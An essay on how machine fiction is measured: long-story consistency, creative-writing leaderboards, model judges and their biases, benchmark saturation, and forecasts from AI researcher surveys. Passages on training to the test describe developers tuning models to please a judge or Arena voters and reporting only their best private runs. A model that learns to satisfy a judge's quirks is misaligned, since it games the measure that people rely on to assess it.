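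So whether a model loses track of a long story depends partly on the tools it has. But even at a steady error rate, a novel would contain many errors. If the last 10,000 words are typical, a 100,000-word story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with the record would contain about 72 contradictions.

That number depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna made 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, using Li and colleagues' way of counting, when it wrote a story in one go. That is nearly 50 times the rate they reported for the older GPT-5. The two studies used different judges, which probably explains most of the difference, since a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. Human readers in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) found only about 0.1 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories written with the two most consistent methods. The rise with length is more believable than any of the totals because Wan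 and Chen used the same judge throughout. Even so, *ConWriter* (2026) found that longer stories usually carry more risk but don't always have a higher error rate.

We know much less about whether these long stories are any good. A novel can be free of contradictions and still be dull for long stretches. Wan and Chen's automated judge gave both methods about 9 out of 10 for writing quality at every length, but no people read the stories. To find out, researchers would have to pay people to read whole machine-written and human-written novels without knowing which were which.

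### A ranking below pulp fiction

One recent study seems to show that machine fiction is worse than even formulaic human fiction. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, scored 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on how they handle culture, emotion and philosophical questions. Fifty were classics by authors such as Chekhov, Joyce and Borges, 30 came from commercial genre magazines of 1880 to 1950, and 20 were by language models.

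| What the score covers | Classics | Pulp fiction | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 3.96 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| Emotion | 4.15 | 4.04 | 3.36 |
| Philosophical questions | 3.95 | 3.68 | 2.59 |
| Average | 4.02 | 3.85 | 2.83 |

Wang and Zhou argue that models can learn to portray emotion from patterns in text, but that writing about culture and philosophy requires an author to take a stance. They say the score gap between classics and machine stories is about twice as large for culture and philosophy as for emotion, but in points it is about 1.7 to 1.8 times as large. Relative to the variation in scores within each group, the gap is 1.6 times as large for culture and 1.4 times for philosophy.

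Wang and Zhou's choice of machine stories is a more serious problem. All 20 came from a dataset published in 2024, with stories by versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama, so the models were at least two years out of date when the paper appeared. Wang and Zhou also deliberately included five stories that human raters had scored poorly, while the classics were among the most admired stories of 155 years. We can't infer from this how a story by Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would score.

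No literary critic scored the stories either. GPT-5-mini did, and a second model, Claude Sonnet, ranked a sample of 30 stories similarly. GPT-5-mini's scores for the classics and the pulp stories didn't differ significantly on any of the three measures. That could mean that pulp writers were better than critics thought, or that the scores don't measure what makes the classics good.

Wang and Zhou also had GPT-5-mini score every story from its title and author alone, without the text. Each group's average changed by at most 0.09 points. They take this as a sign that the scores are robust, and say the judge can't have relied on reputation because the machine stories' titles carry no literary information. But if so, there was nothing in the titles to justify the low scores those stories received. Perhaps the judge marks down any story it doesn't recognise. The scores did match established critical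 opinion for 13 of 15 pairs of stories, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the judge may have learned that opinion in training.

GPT-5-mini gave lower marks to 20 stories by models from 2024 than to published human fiction, but it gave nearly the same marks without reading any of the stories. The comparison would be more convincing if the judge had to read the stories to mark them, and if the human stories were unfamiliar to the model.

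## Measuring how fast machine writing has improved

We can't tell from marks like GPT-5-mini's whether the stories of 2026 are better than those of 2024. Measuring the pace of improvement takes at least two measurements made in the same way. For writing, the requests, the comparison texts, the judges, the length of the texts and the elicitation must all stay the same.

Suppose a model's stories beat students' stories in 40% of comparisons in 2025, and a newer model's stories beat them in 50% in 2026. The newer model may write better, but two equally good models could produce the same figures if the organisers used weaker students the second time, recruited readers with different tastes or let the second model revise its drafts. If several of these changed at once, nobody could work out how much of the ten-point rise came from the model.

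### What the best-known tests score

EQ-Bench, a website that ranks models on emotional intelligence and writing, has already replaced its writing test once and lists the older one as "Legacy" beside the current Creative Writing v3. CodeSOTA, a catalogue of benchmarks, describes the current method. Each model answers 32 writing prompts three times, for 96 texts in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, grades each text against a list of criteria, then compares pairs of texts by different models. A formula like those used to rate chess players converts the wins and their margins into a rating. According to EVY, which sells a writing assistant, Claude Opus 4.7 led in April 2026 with a rating of 2216, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1991.

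Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on its visitors instead. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The creative writing category counts votes on creative requests. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 1,525 points, four more than the model in second place. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a comparison with probability

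1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of four points means winning 50.6%.

Arena holds very little constant. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which covers 128,287 Arena items, notes that different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt. The competing models also change, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new ones every few days in October. Visitors choose what to ask, and they may ask for harder things after watching models improve.

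Lech Mazur, who publishes several tests of language models, came closer to a fixed scale. His story benchmark asks each model for 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, each of which must include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a motivation and a tone. In the original version, seven language models graded each story on 16 questions, and a model's score was its average grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* stops at the results of 8 August 2025, which cover 50 models, and marks the benchmark "Flawed".

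Mazur has since moved to comparing stories in pairs. The new ratings average zero across all the models in the comparison, so a model's rating can fall while its stories stay the same. For example, if three models are rated 1, 0 and −1, adding a fourth that is two points better than the best of them lowers each of their ratings by 0.75, and the old leader drops from 1 to 0.25. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for leaving the new ratings out of its capabilities index.

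Hemingway-bench, by the data company Surge AI, is the only one of these tests with expert human judges. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other professionals compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They had made more than 5,000 comparisons when the company described the method. The ratings cover much more than fiction, with requests ranging from bedtime stories to emails to a landlord.

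| Test | What models write | Who judges | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | Answers to 32 fixed prompts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Standing relative to other models |
| Arena, creative writing | Whatever visitors request | Visitors | Standing relative to other models |
| Mazur, original version | 500 short stories with ten required elements | Seven language models | Average grade from 0 to 10 |
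| Mazur, newer version | Short stories with ten required elements | Language models | Standing relative to other models |
| Hemingway-bench | Creative, business and everyday texts | Professional writers | Standing relative to other models |

None of these scores compares the machine's text with a person's, so even a steady rise in all of these rankings over several years would not show how far a model is from a good human writer.

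### Language models as judges

A model judge is a language model that scores texts in place of readers. It is cheap to run, and fatigue doesn't affect its scores. If its version and instructions stay fixed, its standard also stays the same from year to year, which no group of readers can guarantee, but its scores can still be consistently wrong.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model judges agree with people about fiction, using 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories in which readers' votes favoured one of the two. The best ready-made judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which EQ-Bench also uses. It picked the readers' favourite 73% of the time. Judges that the researchers trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%.

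Even an unbiased judge with 73% accuracy would understate one model's lead over another. Suppose people prefer one model's stories in 60% of comparisons, and the judge disagrees with them at random 27% of the time. The judge will then pick that model's stories in 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27, or about 55%, of comparisons. Detecting this smaller lead takes nearly five times as many comparisons, which is practical when a computer makes them.

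More comparisons don't help if the judge's mistakes favour a certain kind of text. Fein and colleagues discuss model judges' biases towards length and style. EQ-Bench is designed to limit the effects of length, order of presentation, wordiness and incoherent poetic language, but it doesn't correct for a judge's bias towards its own writing. In 2024, EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, which tested how well models judge fiction, already had separate columns for bias towards a judge's own texts and towards texts by related models.

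This matters because the judge and April's leader are both Claude models. Professional writers' ratings on Hemingway-bench give some reason to suspect that the judge favours Claude. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5 is 34 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 7 below Claude Opus 4.7. On EQ-Bench it was 33 points above Sonnet and 192 below Opus. Even if the two scales stretch differences by different amounts, that can't explain why GPT-5.5 is close to Opus on one and closer to Sonnet on the other. Favouritism by the judge could explain it, but so could the different requests or chance, since each Hemingway-bench rating is uncertain by about 17 points either way.

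Surge AI makes a stronger accusation, reporting that expert writers and the EQ-Bench judge chose the same text "as little as 43% of the time", below the 50% expected by chance. In one example, models were asked for a story about leaving high school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time used four metaphors in its first five sentences and described the character's life years after college. Several expert judges unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story, but the EQ-Bench judge rated the other model's story higher on seven of nine criteria, including coherence and avoiding clichés. It did mark that story down for wordiness and "poetic overload", so the corrections worked as intended, but the other criteria outweighed them.

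Surge AI sells expert judgment and is promoting its own benchmark, and "as little as" suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results. Readers on Reddit also have different tastes from professional writers, as the experiments with MFA writers suggest, so the same judge could agree with Reddit's voters 73% of the time and with professionals much less often.

Model judges and professionals also disagree about which models write best. In Mazur's pairwise ratings of April 2026, GPT-5.4 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro came 15th of 23. Surge AI's professionals rate Gemini 3.1 Pro 88 points above GPT-5.4, which means choosing its text over GPT-5.4's about 62% of the time. Mazur's stories must include ten specified elements, and GPT-5.4 may be better at this than at writing a wedding speech. Still, measuring progress with these two rankings would give different results.

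### When a test runs out of room

A test reaches saturation when it can no longer tell the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which first appeared in February, looked for this in 60 benchmarks that use only text. For each one, they took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best and divided it by the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it could vary by chance. They called the result R and calculated

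saturation = e^(−R²)

The value is close to 1 when the top five models have nearly equal scores. The researchers called saturation "high" starting at 0.7, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

That count depends on Akhtar and colleagues' unusual choice to replace the number of questions in each benchmark with its square root, which they did to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model answers 92% of 10,000 questions correctly and the fifth-best answers 90%. The saturation is 0.78, which is high, if we treat the test as having 100 questions, but practically zero if we count all 10,000, because the gap is then about five standard errors. When the researchers used the full counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of their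 five categories. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore less secure than the finding that some are much more saturated than others.

Larger tests were less saturated, though this partly follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Of the tests released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be chance. Tests put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private. Tests with free-form answers saturated about as often as tests with fixed choices, so asking for prose doesn't by itself keep a test from saturating.

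Akhtar and colleagues designed their formula for scores such as the percentage of correct answers. They say that Elo ratings and model judges' scores need other estimates of uncertainty, so we can't apply the result of 29 in 60 directly to tests of writing. But the same distinction is useful. An Elo rating has no ceiling, unlike a grade from 0 to 10, but it can still stop separating the leading models, which Akhtar and colleagues would call stagnation. Arena's four-point lead and the top four places on Hemingway-bench, where the uncertainty is larger than the gaps, both look like stagnation.

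Mazur's constrained story test was reportedly near its ceiling by October 2026. If so, the best models can fit ten assigned elements into a few hundred words and satisfy the graders. Their stories could still get better, but the test would barely register the improvement because scores have little room left to rise.

### What the professional writers' ratings show

Surge AI's ratings are the best evidence here on recent progress, because people with relevant skill made the comparisons and the company publishes the uncertainty. The table shows some of the Hemingway-bench ratings from late November 2026, which appear in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The last column uses the Elo formula.

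| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Chance that a judge prefers Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1110 | 1091 to 1130 | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1105 | 1084 to 1126 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1095 | 1071 to 1118 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1057 | 1037 to 1076 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1056 | 1031 to 1081 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1047 | 1026 to 1068 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1045 | 1029 to 1061 | 59% |
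| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1016 | 995 to 1037 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 954 | 929 to 980 | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 803 | 781 to 824 | 85% |

When Surge AI first published the ranking, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were its top three. In November they were 12th, 10th and 23rd. The best models had clearly improved, but not by much. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 seven months later, in June 2026. Professionals who compared the two would choose the newer model's text about 58% of the time (53% to 62%, allowing for the uncertainty in both ratings).

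Models behind the leaders improved faster. Moonshot's Kimi models rose from 883 for Kimi K2 Instruct to 1069 for Kimi K3, a difference that implies the newer model would beat the older one in 74% of comparisons. Anthropic's Opus models gained almost nothing between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. How fast machine writing is improving therefore depends on whether we mean the best model or the typical one.

These ratings are less informative about fiction, because they mix stories with business documents and messages. They also leave out some of the newest models. Surge AI lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in its tests of office work but not in Hemingway-bench.

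Counting features of the prose doesn't settle the matter either. NC-Bench's *AI-ism word frequency*, a software vendor's test of how well models avoid stock machine vocabulary, ranks the GPT-4o of August 2024 78th, with a score of 2.9%. The same version in the same setting ranks fourth in the benchmark's *Sentence opener variety*, with 84.8%. Claude Sonnet's score for varied openings fell from 79.7% for version 3.5 to 75.8% for version 4 and 72.8% for version 4.5. Somebody who measured only vocabulary would conclude that prose has improved since 2024, the opposite of what sentence openings alone would suggest.

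### Training to a published standard

Once a test has a public ranking, developers have a reason to make their models do well on it. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 drafts, keeps the one that a judge scores highest and trains the model to write more like it. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with good readers' ratings, the chosen draft will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in the judge's scores but only about 1.25 above it in the readers' ratings.

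Repeating this can make the real half disappear. The model learns whatever the winning drafts have in common, so if the judge likes metaphors, the model learns to use more of them. One or two more may improve a dull page, but the judge may keep rewarding them even when they appear in four of every five sentences, which Surge AI's expert complained about and which does not improve the writing. A developer who trains with a similar model judge may teach a model the same habits without ever looking at EQ-Bench.

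Human voting has the same weakness if the voters rush. Surge AI claims that Arena's users often spend only a few seconds on a choice, which favours confident prose and neat formatting over coherence. A quick reader would miss the error in one story it has seen, in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there.

Meta's experience suggests that tuning can matter a lot to a model's rank on Arena. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explaining that the model Meta had released ranked lower because it had "no tuning for that at all", meaning for Arena. A tuned version would presumably have pleased Arena's voters more, and so been better at what Arena measures. But it would be a mistake to treat its rank as that of the model people could actually use.

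Developers can also gain from luck. Some privately tested several unreleased versions on Arena and published only the best result. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points (about the same as on Hemingway-bench), the highest rating will on average be 15 points too high. That is nearly four times Claude Fable 5.2's lead on Arena in November.

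None of these tests would penalise a model for telling everyone the same story because, as Gwern points out in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, existing benchmarks score each text in isolation. Training a model to give the safest winning answer every time will therefore raise its score, even if its stories become more alike.

To detect training to the test, a researcher could show the same texts from the old and new models to readers who had no part in the ranking. If the new model's lead is large on the published test but small among those readers, much of the gain came from learning the test.

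### Why prose may improve more slowly than mathematics and code

A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem or run its code to see whether it works, so developers can have the model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward only the successes. No program can check whether a story is good. Fein and colleagues explain that training in fields without checkable answers depends on a model of what human raters prefer. This training can make a language model better at producing what the raters reward, but it cannot detect when the raters are wrong.

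Such a reward can also lead a model to always write what a small majority prefers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a story with a tidy ending and 40% prefer an open one. A reward model that learns their average preference will score the tidy ending higher, and a writing model trained to maximise that score will write a tidy ending every time. Favouring one answer does no harm in mathematics, because the other answers are wrong.

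If this explanation is right, a new model will usually gain more on checkable work than on prose. Surge AI tests some of the same models on both, which allows a rough comparison. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, scores rose from 11.2% to 31.2% on healthcare office work and from 18.3% to 36.5% on finance. The prose rating, from Hemingway-bench, went from 1110 to 1095, which is no clear change. These results fit the prediction, but percentages and Elo points have no common unit, and a program may not be able to check all of the office work.

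Google's models fit this pattern less well. Gemini 3 Flash scores 1052 on Hemingway-bench, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 1093, level with Fable 5.1. But Gemini 3.8 Flash passes only 2.0% of attempts on the healthcare test, which we wouldn't expect from one of the best writers if prose always lagged behind. Google may have worked harder on how the Flash models write.

Developer effort is the main alternative to the explanation based on checkable answers, and OpenAI's statements support this alternative. On 11 March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had trained a model that was good at creative writing, and posted its story about AI and grief. He said it was the first time something written by AI had really struck him. In January 2026, he reportedly admitted that the company had got GPT-5.2's writing wrong after putting most of its effort into reasoning, coding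 and engineering, and promised that later versions would write better.

The March 2025 story is evidence that the unreleased model could write at least one text that impressed its maker, but it doesn't show how often the model could do so. The admission about GPT-5.2 is more informative because it went against the company's interest. If a developer can make a model's prose worse by working on something else, then some of the lag in writing comes from developers' choices about what to work on.

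Later ratings are consistent with this. On Hemingway-bench, GPT-5.2 scores 954, GPT-5.4 985, GPT-5.5 1035 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1057. Professional writers would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's text to GPT-5.2's about 64% of the time, even though prose was no easier to check than before. The version of GPT-5.2 in the ChatGPT product already scored 994, so different post-training of the same generation made a difference of about 40 points. GPT-4.5, the older model that users had liked better, isn't on the list, so these ratings can't show whether OpenAI's newer models write as well as it did.

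There is also little academic research on training models to write stories. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) found that the story-generation systems they surveyed relied almost entirely on prompts. They found no established method for training a model to tell stories, either from examples or through rewards. Their survey covers research that draws on theories of narrative, and AI companies may have better methods that they don't publish. But researchers have hardly tried training, so it is too early to say that it can't produce better fiction. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o that MFA writers preferred had learned from authors' books instead of raters' choices, which suggests that training on ratings is not the only way to improve prose.

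The two explanations may be connected. If a company can measure its progress in mathematics every hour but has to pay writers to judge its progress in prose, it will probably spend more on mathematics. Checkable answers would then matter because they attract effort, and a company that made prose a priority could close much of the gap. If reliance on ratings is a deeper obstacle, the gap should persist even then. OpenAI's ratings since GPT-5.2 favour the first possibility, but they cover only one company, which had the easier task of recovering from its own mistake.

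In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI claimed new improvements for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, respectively. A developer has seen more of its model's output than anyone else, so its claim is a reason to run a test. The test is still necessary because the developer also chose which output to describe.

### A test that could be repeated

A fair test would start with human texts. The organisers could commission 500 short briefs and have people at three levels, such as amateurs, MFA graduates and authors with published books, write a story for each. Three levels would make the test last longer, because once models beat the amateurs 95% of the time, the test could still measure progress against the other two groups.

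Each year the best models would write stories from the same briefs, and new readers would choose between a machine's story and a person's without knowing which was which. The organisers should get stories from each model in two ways. In one, the model gets only the brief and a single attempt. In the other, a skilled person works with the model and has a fixed budget for examples, revision and choosing between drafts. The first measures what an ordinary user gets, and the second comes closer to measuring what the model can do.

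Every round should also include the machine stories from the round before. Suppose a model's stories beat the human ones 45% of the time in 2026. In 2027 the same stories win only 40% of the time, because readers have tired of that style, while a new model's stories win 50%. Comparing 50% with the previous year's 45% would show an improvement of five percentage points, but the difference is ten points when the 2027 readers judge both sets of stories.

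The test also needs enough readers. Suppose readers truly prefer the machine's stories 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling this from an even split, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the organisers need about 780 independent judgments. But 20 judgments by the same person are not independent, since someone who likes plain prose will like it all afternoon. If each reader gives m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number rises by a factor of

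1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the test needs about 2,270 judgments from 114 readers.

| What the test should detect | Independent judgments | With 20 per reader and a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A preference of 60% instead of 50% | 190 | 560 |
| A preference of 55% instead of 50% | 780 | 2,270 |
| A rise from 55% to 60% between two rounds | 1,530 in each round | 4,450 in each round |

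The last row matters most for measuring the pace of improvement. Detecting a five-point change between rounds takes about twice as many judgments per round as detecting a five-point lead in a single round, because the results of both rounds are uncertain.

Asking each reader for only five judgments lowers the factor to 1.4, and the second row then needs only about 1,100 judgments, though from 219 readers. Judgments of the same pair of stories are correlated too, as they were in the experiments with MFA writers, where the experts' kappa was 0.41. If five experts judged each pair and each expert gave 20 judgments, the second row would need roughly 3,550 judgments on about 710 pairs, so even 500 briefs would be too few unless models wrote more than one story for some of them. At the rate of $75 for ten judgments used in those experiments, the readers would cost about $27,000, which is very little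 for a company that wants to show its model can write.

The briefs and the human stories should stay unpublished, but secrecy won't last forever, because sending a brief to a company's model reveals it to the company. The organisers could retire a fifth of the briefs after each round, publish those so that others can check the work, and add new ones. The remaining four fifths would let them compare one round with the next.

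Before each round, the organisers should announce which models they will test, how long the stories must be and how they will treat refusals. In Mazur's ratings of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of 400 requests, but its rating covered only the stories it wrote. The organisers should also have each model write ten stories for a few of the briefs and ask readers how many different stories they think they have read, since a model could otherwise do well every year with one good plot.

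## Which limits are likely to last

A yearly test can only measure models that already exist. To predict what later models will do, people often reason from the record of past claims. Applied to the claim that no language model can write a good novel, their argument runs:

1. Many claims about what language models couldn't do have become false.
2. The claim about novels is of the same kind.
3. The causes that made models improve are still at work.
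4. So the claim about novels will become false as well.

The conclusion includes no date, so someone who believes it could wait fifty years for a good machine-written novel and still insist that one was coming. A forecast also needs the rate at which claims about models' limits go out of date, and that rate depends on which claims people count.

### Which claims people remember

Take an invented example. An enthusiast remembers 20 limit claims from three years ago, and 14 of them have become false. If claims become false at a constant rate, the time it takes for half of them to do so (their half-life) is

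half-life = 3 × ln 2 / ln(20/6)

which is about 1.7 years. Now suppose critics made another 20 claims that year, all of which are still true. Nobody remembers them, because a claim that stays true gives people little reason to bring it up. Of all 40 claims, 26 are still true, and the half-life is about 4.8 years. The estimated chance that a new claim becomes false within three years drops from 70% to 35%.

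People also forget claims that became false, because hardly anyone writes about a fault that developers fixed within weeks. If the 20 forgotten claims had all become false within the three years, the half-life would be only 1.1 years. So a remembered list is unreliable, and we don't know whether it makes the half-life look too long or too short.

The constant rate is doubtful too. Suppose 16 of the 40 claims have a half-life of one year and the other 24 will never become false. After three years, 14 have become false and 26 still hold, just as before. At a constant rate, about nine of those 26 would become false in the next three years, but at most two can, because only two of the short-lived claims are left. A claim that has survived several generations of models, while capable people tried to overturn it, is therefore more likely to last than one made last month.

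A fairer count starts from a list written before anyone knew the results. Davis and Marcus came close to this when they reran all their GPT-3 prompts, not just the failures. They found little change.

### A better version of the argument

Enthusiasts can strengthen their case by examining critics' explanations for models' limits instead of counting the claims that proved wrong. Marcus and Hofstadter each gave a plausible explanation of why a whole design would fail, but later models of much the same design did much better on the same examples. The current claim that text predictors can't write a good novel because they have no inner life is the same type of explanation, so we should want more than plausibility before we believe it.

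This is a good reason for doubt that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, though it has its own selection problem, since people are most likely to retest famous failures. It also gives no positive reason to expect models to succeed, because a limit can be real even if the explanation for it is wrong.

### Sorting limits by cause

The cause of the failure determines whether a claim about novels is the same kind of claim as one about counting trophies. At least six causes matter for writing.

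| Cause | Example | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too little scale or data | GPT-2 gives the wrong number of trophies | A larger model or more text |
| Poor elicitation | A model gets a long sum wrong when it has to answer at once | A better prompt, tools or more time |
| Text encoding | A model miscounts the letters in a word | Spelling the word out, a program that counts, or a different encoding |
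| Training reward | A model gives every story a tidy ending | Rewarding something else, or training on chosen books |
| Missing facts | A eulogy leaves out the nickname that only the family used | Giving the model the facts |
| A definition that requires a human author | "Literature is something that people write" | Only a different definition |

Limits caused by too little scale or data are the least likely to last while developers keep building larger models. One sign of such a limit is that the failure shrinks steadily from the small models in a family to the large ones. GPT-4o can't write stories as long as GPT-5's, which may be partly due to scale or data, though OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 to give longer answers.

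A better prompt can suddenly remove a limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models' performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A claim about what a model can do with the best possible prompt is therefore risky even if no new model is due. A claim about what ordinary users get from a one-line request is safer, because it also depends on the users' habits.

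Encoding text as tokens makes some tasks harder but not impossible, such as rhyming or counting the letters in "strawberry". Developers may keep using tokens for years, but that doesn't mean models will keep miscounting letters, since a model can run a short program to count them.

Limits caused by the training reward are harder to remove. If raters prefer tidy endings, a larger model trained on their ratings may just get better at writing tidy endings. To remove the limit, a developer has to want something else and find a way to reward it. Of the limits that better training could remove, these will probably last longest in public chatbots. They needn't last in every model, since cheap fine-tuning reversed the MFA writers' verdict on GPT-4o. For years, a critic could therefore be right about the limits of the assistant most people use but wrong to assume they apply to everything the same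 technology can do.

No amount of training can give a model a fact that it has no way of learning. Suppose a family called a dead man by one of 1,000 equally likely nicknames and never wrote it down. Even a gifted writer would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. A model can invent a touching nickname, but it almost certainly won't be his. His daughter could remove this limit by typing the name. If a history book depends on papers in an attic, someone has to retrieve them first.

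Most complaints about machine writing have several causes at once. Dull stories could be due to a small model, a prompt written with little effort, a reward that favors caution or a lack of interesting facts to work with. Changing one of these while keeping the others fixed can show how much it matters. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's prose without making the model any larger, so a large part of its earlier failure can't have been due to its size.

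### When the definition requires a human author

If literature is by definition something that people write, a language model cannot write it. Even if a person and a model wrote identical stories, without the model having seen the person's, only the person's copy would be literature. A more capable model may write a better story, but it still won't be a person, so the definition will exclude that story too.

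Some claims about what language models cannot write rest on a definition that requires a human author. No gain in capability can refute these claims, because the definition depends on who produced the text. A remarkable machine novel might persuade people to give up the definition, but they would then be making a new claim, and the old one would still be true under the old definition.

Rules can have the same effect. The Caine Prize bars AI-generated text from its 2027 award, so no machine can legitimately win it, however good its stories are. Surveys of AI researchers leave such cases out. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, and gave serving on a jury as an example.

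These definitions are easy to confuse with predictions. "A machine can't write convincingly about grief because it has never grieved" is a prediction about the effect on readers, although it sounds like a claim about authorship. A blind test could refute it. If a critic then says that the story isn't *really* about grief, they have switched from a prediction to a definition.

### Whether models will keep improving

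The argument also assumes that whatever improved past models will go on improving new ones. Recent evidence from software favours this. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) rates models by the length of task they can complete in half of attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It fits a trend only to models from before the era of coding agents, then compares it with the eight leading models released afterwards. All eight did better than the trend predicted, and the median model handled tasks 3.6 times as long as predicted. The paper warns that the choice of models, changes in the mix of tasks and measurement problems may have affected the result.

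If the recent trend continues, around December 2026 models will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a working week, and around September 2027 they will do the same on tasks that take a working month. On the slower long-term trend, those dates are November 2027 and November 2028. These trends are based on benchmark tasks with a clear test of success, and the data don't show how long a piece of fiction can be before readers lose interest. The faster trend reaches tasks that take a year of full-time work around the start of 2029, but that date may not apply to novels, even if a novel takes a year to write.

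AI systems now also do part of the research that improves them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a working paper from September 2026, reports that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while those of 2023 could complete only tasks that take a few seconds. It notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive.

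The working paper gives several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work, including its many clear measures of success. Faster research should help with limits that come from scale and elicitation, and perhaps with designing better rewards. It would help less with deciding which stories to reward, because fiction has few clear measures of success.

### What AI researchers expected

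The research group AI Impacts has run four surveys, which are useful here because they have used a fixed list of tasks since 2016. Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to the group's page on it. For that survey, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and collected around 250 estimates for each task. Four of the tasks involve writing or music.

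| Task | What the system has to do | Where people could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| School essay | Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | Plagiarism detectors look for copying, so an essay could pass and still be obviously machine-written |
| Bestseller | Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | Sales also depend on fame and marketing |
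| Hit song | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, as a complete audio file | A song can be good enough and never become a hit |
| Imitation | Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | The answer depends on the artist and the listeners |

All four also depend on what counts as "feasible". The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to. A machine-written bestseller could therefore be feasible without existing. Conversely, a film star's machine-written memoir might become a bestseller despite dreadful prose, so its sales would not prove that the prose was good enough.

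*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reported that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of being able to write school essays by 2026 and a bestseller by 2049. By 2023, respondents expected all four tasks to be feasible within ten years, which made the date for a bestseller at least sixteen years earlier. They gave the imitation song at least an even chance by 2028. The expected dates for the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Judging by a chart published with the peer-reviewed results (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), the date for a bestseller moved earlier by more than the date for any other near-term task.

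The essay forecast was probably too late, since a good chatbot could write a competent history essay without copying it by 2023. But one early arrival is only weak evidence of poor forecasting. Each forecast date is the point by which forecasters put the chance of success at 50%, so about half of the milestones should arrive early if the forecasters are well calibrated. We would need to check the whole list to tell whether they are. Grace and colleagues kept old tasks in the survey whether or not they thought machines had already achieved them, so respondents in 2023 were still predicting when a system would write the essay.

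The surveys also ask when machines will do everything better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents are asked about all tasks, and others about all occupations. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by the following years.

| When researchers answered | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

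The last row comes from the newest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Its 1,580 respondents answered 21 months before the results appeared, so their expectations predate the models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

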